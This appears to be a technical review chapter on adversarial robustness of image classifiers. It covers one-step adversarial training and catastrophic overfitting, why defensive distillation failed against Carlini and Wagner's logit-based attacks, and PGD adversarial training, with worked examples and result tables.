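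They tested each model with 20 attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in the training, and reported its error rate under the most damaging one. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger classifier, this was 44.4% after ordinary training, 34.5% after one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training. Ensemble adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The ensemble-trained model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defended models.

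Ensemble adversarial training protects mainly against transferred attacks. Attackers with full access to the network who took several steps, or one random step followed by a gradient step, did about as well as they did against ordinary one-step adversarial training. Training on the new random-step attack did not help either. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate under that attack but only 18.0% accurate under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the image back within the permitted budget after each.

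### Random starts bring one-step training back

By 2018 researchers who wanted robustness to white-box attacks trained against PGD, which multiplies the computation by roughly the number of steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, argued that one step is enough if the attack starts from a suitable random point. For each image their method does the following:

1. Draw every entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
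2. Add α·sign(∇loss(θ, x + δ, y)) to δ, with the gradient taken at the random starting point.
3. Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights using the loss at x + δ.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
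| One step of 8/255, starting from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

This robustness was not an artefact of masked gradients. Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks, for which exact verification is feasible, and proved that 96.8% of test images were safe from every change of up to 0.1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training.

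Their claim that one-step training is as effective as PGD training is too strong for CIFAR-10, where PGD training was more than four points ahead in their own experiment. Most of their headline saving in time comes from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which speed up PGD training too. They reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, whereas the original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training about three times as fast.

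### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on one-step examples becomes moderately robust and then loses all resistance to multi-step attacks within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training set). *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network had become more robust.

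Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by adding variety to the changes. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network may learn to resist only those extreme changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against PGD but forcing every final change to one of those two values. The networks reached a robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

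They proposed that a random start helps because it makes the change shorter. The random starting value and the gradient step partly cancel when they have opposite signs, and clipping removes any excess when they have the same sign. For a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the root-mean-square change per value is about 7.1/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the single step is less likely to go wrong. To test this, they used a fixed step of 7/255 from the original image, without a random start. With training stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255.

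A random start therefore shifts the problem to larger budgets but does not remove it. In their experiments, it raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Stopping before the collapse saves some robustness, but at 16/255 one-step training still reached only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

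To track the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. This cosine dropped sharply when the network collapsed, which links catastrophic overfitting to the curved loss surface that Tramèr's team had described. The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and only a few filters, so it does not require a large or deep network.

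### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a term to the training loss that rewards a high cosine similarity between the two gradients. It prevented the collapse even at large budgets, but the extra gradient computations use up much of the time saved by taking only one step.

Later remedies were designed to give the same protection with less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning logits instead of gradients halved GradAlign's training time and improved its results. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the noise added to the image. N-FGSM, also from 2022, uses stronger noise than the budget allows and, according to the survey of remedies in *SORA* (2026), omits the final clipping. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces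 the random start with one based on perturbations computed earlier in training. Other methods adjust the step size for each image or penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

The remedies were hard to compare because each paper used its own network and training schedule. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained all of them for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no extra data. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

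| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10 training time | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes | 16.62% |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 minutes | 24.86% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 minutes | 25.37% |
| Prior-guided start | 79.72% | 49.89% | 44 minutes | 26.29% |
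| LIET (removes label information) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes | 26.64% |
| NuAT (penalises output differences) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes | 14.41% |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes | 21.44% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM scores 37.28% instead of zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation images, which usually predates any collapse. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The one-step methods use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights, and they clearly surpass PGD training only when PGD training does not use it. When both use it, the best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD training in well under half the time. The reliability of one-step methods is a greater concern than their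 average accuracy. NuAT did best of them on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, and the robust accuracy of ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, had a standard deviation of 25 points across three CIFAR-10 runs.

### Why training does not recover

Researchers still don't agree on an explanation for catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger pattern. Neither observation explains why further training does not restore the lost robustness.

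Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied catastrophic overfitting by saving the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two successive saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Gradient descent corrects only changes that raise the training loss, so it did almost nothing to reverse the drift. The final network showed gradient masking, and its accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%.

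Because the running average of the weights changes slowly, Pan resets the weights to it whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best level. The underlying one-step method, which combines penalties from earlier work, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. None of four runs collapsed with it, and their average robust accuracy was 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% of PGD training with weight averaging. Training took about half as long. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15%, slightly ahead of PGD training's 26.90%, but the reset was never triggered.

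Four runs are too few to rule out further collapses, since Pan calculates that a true collapse rate as high as 53% would be consistent with seeing none. The reset also needs a robust average to return to, so it cannot restore robustness in plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. The result can also depend heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch, and final robust accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

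## Defensive distillation and the attack that broke it

One-step training sometimes masks a network's gradients by accident. Defensive distillation also masks them, through the softmax. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and took the vanishing gradients as a sign of robustness. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner raised the success rate to 100% with attacks that used the logits instead of the probabilities.

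### Training on softened labels

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns to reproduce those probabilities, which contain more information than the original labels. If an untidy 7 receives a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the smaller network learns that this digit also resembles a 1. Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness rather than compression, so they gave both networks the same architecture.

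Their method uses a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature T:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

The ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 20. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
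2. Run this network on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, also at temperature T.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the second network from fitting the training images too closely. But they acknowledged that the second network minimises its loss by reproducing the first one exactly, so perfect training would produce the first network again. They attributed the difference they saw between the two networks in practice to imperfect training.

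### The argument from sensitivity

Their other argument concerned the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output probability with respect to every pixel value. If Fᵢ is the probability of class i at temperature T, its derivative with respect to pixel value xⱼ is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, so a small change to the image affects the output less. This is true only if T is already large compared with the differences between the logits. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/T times the derivative of the gap between the logits, where p is the probability of the leading class. For a gap of 1, p(1 − p)/T falls from 0.197 at T = 1 to 0.0025 at T = 100. For a gap of 10, it rises from 0.000045 to 0.0025 over the same range, because the higher temperature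 moves a very confident network to the steep part of the softmax.

The argument must also hold when the temperature returns to T = 1 in the last step. Papernot and colleagues offered only the intuition that the low sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training" and so persists after the change, and they left a formal analysis to future work.

### The saliency-map attack and the reported results

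Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which aims to make the network output a chosen class by changing as few pixel values as possible. For each pair of values, it computes α, the effect of raising both on the target class's score, and β, their combined effect on all the other scores. Among the pairs with a positive α and a negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ and sets both values to a fixed high level. It repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed values passes a limit, which was 112 in these tests.

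They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

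At T = 100, only four attempts on MNIST succeeded. The defence also had little effect on clean accuracy. At T = 20, the distilled network scored 99.05% on MNIST, against 99.51% for the ordinary network, and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, against 80.95%.

Distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection, which suggests that the protection came from the high temperature rather than the soft labels. Katzir and Elovici (2019) later tested this in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* by training a single network on the original labels at a high temperature, then setting the temperature to 1 for classification. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched the fully distilled network in accuracy and resistance to attack.

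Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients available to an attacker. The mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 after distillation at T = 100. They described this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and concluded that the network had become smoother. But dividing by a temperature of 100 cannot by itself explain a factor of 10³⁰. They were computing with 32-bit numbers, which store positive values at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, so most of the gradients were too small for the computer to represent reliably.

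Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence, but wrote that "it is not clear" how such an attacker could use that knowledge.

### Oversized logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the cause to the size of the logits. The training loss depends only on the logits divided by T, so a network trained at T = 100 can reach the same loss as an ordinary network if its logits are 100 times as large. They stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, which is 83 times as large.

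Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit 10 higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.000045. A network trained at T = 100 learns a gap of 1,000, which the training softmax divides by 100, so it produces the same probabilities and the same loss. At T = 1 the gap is still 1,000, so the wrong class has a probability of exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero and that of the correct class as exactly 1.

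The gradient also disappears, because the derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses this fact to explain why logits help attackers against distillation. With a gap of 10 between logits, the derivative is about 0.000045, which is small but usable. With a gap of 1,000, it is stored as zero, and an attacker who relies on it cannot tell which way to change any pixel.

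Enlarging the logits does not move the decision boundary. If every logit is multiplied by 100, the largest is still the largest, so the network classifies every image as before and the same adversarial examples fool it. A distilled network is not an exact multiple of an ordinary one, because it is trained separately, but the larger logits themselves do not make it more robust.

### Repairing the saliency-map attack

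Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence with small changes to JSMA. That attack originally measured a pixel's effect on the logits, but Papernot's group told them that the tests on distilled networks had used the softmax probabilities, whose gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner restored usable gradients by dividing the logits by T before applying the softmax. They also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β and changed one pixel at a time instead of two.

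The repaired attack made an MNIST network distilled at T = 100 assign the target class to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, about 5% of the image. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the attack on the distilled network, because they had tuned the attack for it.

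The original JSMA also fails on distilled networks, even though it uses logits and so its gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA giving equal weight to all changes in the logits, whether or not they matter. Raising the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, but it may cause JSMA to reject a useful pixel. They add that distillation magnifies this fault by enlarging the logits. Enlargement cannot be the whole reason, however, since multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies every product −αβ by 10,000 and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. Distillation must also alter how the logits of the unlikely classes vary from pixel to pixel.

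### The ℓ2 attack step by step

In their longer paper of the same year, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks for the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms. The ℓ2 attack is the basis of the other two. Like the L-BFGS attack of 2013, it aims to reach a target class t with the smallest possible change, but it searches differently.

**A loss on the logits.** If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′, the loss is

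f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

This is a margin loss, because the difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. With κ = 0, the loss falls as this gap narrows and stays at zero once the target has the highest score. The loss does not use the softmax, so softmax saturation cannot affect it.

Carlini and Wagner keep the pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image. Clipping the pixel values after every step would also keep them in range, but it disturbs optimisers that carry information from one step to the next.

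**The optimisation.** The attack then minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

over w with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of its steps. Several random starting points near the original image reduce the risk of getting stuck in a poor solution.

Because c multiplies the loss here, the attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In the tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but it changed the image more than necessary.

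The attack rounds each pixel value to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, the attack changes values one at a time until it does.

The one-pixel example from the L-BFGS search shows why distillation has no effect on this attack. In that example, after the pixel changes by r, the target's logit trails by 1 − 10r. The margin loss equals this gap up to the boundary at r = 0.1 and is zero beyond it. If c is less than 0.02, the best r is 5c, which is too small to reach the boundary. If c is 0.02 or more, the best r is 0.1, because going further increases the distance without reducing the loss. If distillation makes the logits 100 times as large, the loss up to the boundary becomes 100 − 1,000r. The smallest successful c drops to 0.0002, but the best r is still 0.1.

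The confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue past the decision boundary. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by 20. This requires a larger change to the image, but the network then assigns much higher confidence to the wrong class, which makes the example more likely to transfer to other networks.

For the ℓ0 norm, Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run they restore the pixel that contributed least and keep it fixed, stopping when the attack no longer succeeds. For the ℓ∞ norm, they penalise every value that changes by more than a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% after each success.

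### Why cross-entropy did worse

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss on logits after comparing seven losses on undistilled networks. On MNIST with random targets, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, but their changes to the images were about 25% larger than those made with the margin loss on logits. Attacks using a margin loss on the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time, so using logits made a large difference even without distillation.

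Carlini and Wagner explain the results by following an image in a straight line from the original to an adversarial example. The target class's logit rises almost steadily along the way, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. They put the average gradient of cross-entropy at about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c works well at both points. A c large enough to move the image off the flat part makes the cross-entropy term far outweigh the distance term near the boundary.

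The explanation works for losses that use the probability itself, but it is doubtful for cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm. Katzir and Elovici derive the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class i:

∂loss/∂zᵢ = Pᵢ − yᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the class named in the loss (the target, in a targeted attack) and 0 for the others. If the target's probability is close to zero, the gradient is about −1, which is far from flat. The longer changes may instead arise because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence grows, even after the target has taken the lead, whereas the margin loss stops falling at the boundary. With cross-entropy, a c that is slightly too large therefore pushes the image past the boundary.

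### The outcome

All three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks made networks distilled at T = 100 classify every image as the target class. The table compares the average size of the changes to the images for distilled and ordinary networks, using random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
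| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "has added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples they found rose by 25%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 82%, a larger gain than their wording suggests, but from a very low starting point to just 0.60. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of that size alters each by less than three of the 255 brightness levels. When the attacker could choose the easiest wrong class, the average distance was 0.36, well within RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

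It is also unclear whether the temperature produced the gain. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each of them. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot's group had reported. But the average distance found by the ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They reported this test only for MNIST, so the source of the larger gain on CIFAR-10 remains unknown.

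Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the comparison with newer attacks on 100 MNIST images and a budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 95% under the original evaluation and 99% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a cross-entropy loss. It fell to 1% when they changed the original attack to use logits, and to 0% when APGD used a loss based on logits. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier could have been robust, and the 95% and 99% figures reflect only the failure of those attacks.

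### Transfer from an undefended network

An attacker does not need the defended network's gradients if adversarial examples made for another network also fool it. Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. As they raised the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 20, the share of examples that transferred from one network to the other rose steadily to nearly 100%. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made the attacker use more confident examples but did not stop the attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence for transfer, since this test works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

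Papernot, McDaniel and others reported similar results in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when computed on the distilled networks themselves, but succeeded at every temperature when computed on an undistilled substitute. The researchers trained the substitute using only the labels that the distilled network gave to their queries. They classed distillation as gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that attackers can evade a defence in this way if it interferes with the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

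### The puzzle of the fast gradient sign method

In July 2016 the inventors published further evidence for defensive distillation. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) attacked MNIST networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using all 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

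FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient alone should not weaken it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, inspected the images that FGSM produced from a network distilled at T = 50 on MNIST and found that they were usually identical to the originals. Rounding had made the gradient exactly zero, which has no sign, so the attack changed nothing. Changes computed on a different network fooled the distilled one as easily as an undefended one, and often more easily.

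A one-step attack computed on the distilled network itself also worked if it was targeted. Katzir and Elovici's formula explains why an untargeted one did not. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, whose probability is 1, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a class whose probability is 0, so the gradient is 0 − 1 = −1. Simple targeted attacks published before Carlini and Wagner's could have broken the defence if the attacker's program computed the softmax and the logarithm in a single formula. A program that computes them separately rounds the probability to zero before taking the logarithm, and so loses the gradient. This rounding is probably why Carlini and Wagner saw the targeted L-BFGS attack fail.

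Katzir and Elovici also claimed that distillation protects completely against untargeted attacks, and that no defence can block targeted ones without making the network unable to learn. Neither claim holds. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, because it produces a wrong answer. And a defence can resist targeted attacks without removing the gradient, by making the required change larger than the budget, as adversarial training aims to do.

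Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still resists FGSM after the attacker divides the logits by T, although this division restores the gradients. They could not explain why, and it remains unexplained. They gave no figures, and the report they cited, by Papernot and McDaniel, describes only networks used at temperature 1, so the claim may rest on an unpublished experiment. Carlini and Wagner's targeted version of FGSM was weak in any case. Even with a free choice of step size, it reached a random target on only 42% of MNIST images when the network was undefended.

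### Extended distillation and later variants

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, the inventors Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a replacement. They kept the two networks but dropped the high temperature so that the logits would no longer grow. They also gave the second network an extra output, the outlier class, for inputs that it should reject.

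The new labels depend on how uncertain the first network is about each training image. The defence measures this by running the network 20 times with dropout switched on, so that different units are missing each time, and computing the variance σ of the logits. If σ_max is the largest variance in the training set, the new label gives the outlier class a probability of α·σ/σ_max and the correct class the rest. With the paper's value of α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum variance gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for its true class, while the most uncertain image gets 0.9 and 0.1. The training loss also includes a term that depends on the gap between the logits of the correct class and its closest rival, to protect against very small changes.

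Papernot and McDaniel tested the method only on MNIST. The defended network's clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, so its error rate was about 70% higher. It put fewer than 1% of unaltered digits in the outlier class. Undefended networks misclassified 90.8% of the examples made with a fast gradient attack, 92.2% of those made with JSMA and 96.0% of those made with an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. The defended network recognised or rejected a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples whose changes had an ℓ2 length below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade the defence at confidence settings between 2 and 2.5, a range Papernot and McDaniel call an evasion window.

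Examples transferred from other networks did about as well as those computed on the defended network, which suggests that the new version masks gradients less than the old one. Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary. Its main weakness is that the attacks aimed only at the ten digits and ignored how the defence decides to reject an image. An attack that also minimised the outlier score might have done better.

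Other defences have also produced oversized logits. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one in which the largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded the evaluators of distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant was not enough this time, so they had to look for a loss better suited to the defence.

Researchers also still use temperature as a defence. *E-SMAD* (2026) combines several student networks distilled at different temperatures, and reports that attacks succeed less often when the temperatures are between 20 and 29 than when they are between 2 and 11. Carlini and Wagner's temperature test is a reason for caution, because JSMA's success rate also fell as temperature rose, while the true distance to the nearest adversarial example stayed the same. *E-SMAD*'s protection is weakest against optimisation attacks such as Carlini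 and Wagner's, as expected from their test.

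## Adversarial training against multi-step attacks

Distillation blocked certain attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT (2017) defined a robust network as one with a low loss even on the permitted version of each image that produces the highest loss. To approach this, they trained on examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD), and reported accuracies of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attacks. Outside researchers spent years attacking networks trained this way and lowered these figures by only a few points.

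### The min-max problem

The goal is to choose the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack on one image. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the worst-case loss low on average. The attacker moves second and knows the weights, so the formula assumes white-box access. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

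Earlier methods fit the same formula. FGSM is a one-step attempt to solve the inner problem, and training on FGSM examples solves the outer problem as if the loss were linear in δ. Two earlier groups had posed a min-max problem for neural networks, but they considered the inner part too hard to solve, so they also replaced it with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues tried to solve the inner problem without replacing it in this way.

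### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size, and the clipping returns every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. This clipping is the projection in "projected gradient descent", and it finds the nearest permitted change. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. It also keeps pixel values within the valid brightness range. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the budget.

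Kurakin and colleagues had already used this update, starting from the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, so that repeated runs explore different parts of it.

Take an image of two pixels with brightness levels of 100 and 200, a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 5. Suppose that the loss near this image is

loss = 1 + 0.03δ₂ + 0.01δ₁(δ₂ − 1)

The gradient has the entries 0.01(δ₂ − 1) and 0.03 + 0.01δ₁. From a random start of (3, 0), PGD takes these two steps:

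| Step | Change before | Gradient | After adding 5 × sign | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (−0.01, 0.06) | (−2, 5) | (−2, 5) | 1.07 |
| 2 | (−2, 5) | (0.04, 0.01) | (3, 10) | (3, 8) | 1.45 |

The altered pixels are now 103 and 208. The first pixel went down and then up again, because brightening the second pixel reversed the first one's effect on the loss. FGSM cannot make this correction because it uses only the gradient at the original image. That gradient is (−0.01, 0.03), so FGSM changes the pixels by −8 and 8, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.68.

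A third PGD step reaches (8, 8), where the loss is 1.80, the highest the budget allows. But a run that starts at (−5, −5) ends at (−8, −8), where the loss is 1.48. That point is a local maximum, meaning that every small permitted move from it lowers the loss, so PGD stays there.

### The training loop

The training method alternates between the two problems:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. For each image, draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
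3. Apply the PGD update K times with the current weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images x + δ, and update the weights.
5. Return to step 1 and attack the next batch with the new weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on both altered and unaltered images, but this loop trains only on altered ones. One PGD run per image is enough, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

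For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255, so each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

### The case for PGD as the strongest first-order attack

PGD is a first-order attack, meaning that it uses gradients but no higher derivatives. If it often stopped at poor local maxima, as in the run that ended at (−8, −8), training against it would leave the network vulnerable to more damaging changes. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

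The runs ended at different local maxima, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget (a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 for CIFAR-10), and the angles between the changes were close to 90°. Between two maxima the loss dipped, but it stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so no one-step attack would have found them.

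Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack (one that relies only on gradients) will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which offers security only against attackers with limited computing power.

### What the restarts do not exclude

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. If only one start in a million led to such a point, 100,000 restarts would still miss it about 90% of the time.

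Runs of the attack can have different outcomes even when their losses are tightly clustered, because a slightly higher loss can change the predicted class of an image close to the decision boundary. On MNIST, the trained network was 91.8% accurate against a single run of 100 steps and 89.3% accurate against the best of 20 runs.

A further problem is that the attacker wants a wrong answer, and a high cross-entropy loss is only a proxy for one. Cevher argues in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* that maximising cross-entropy can therefore produce weak attacks. Suppose there are ten classes and one change to the image lowers the correct class's probability to 0.15, while the other nine get about 0.094 each. The loss is 1.90, but the answer is still correct. Another change gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The loss is only 0.80,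 but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first change.

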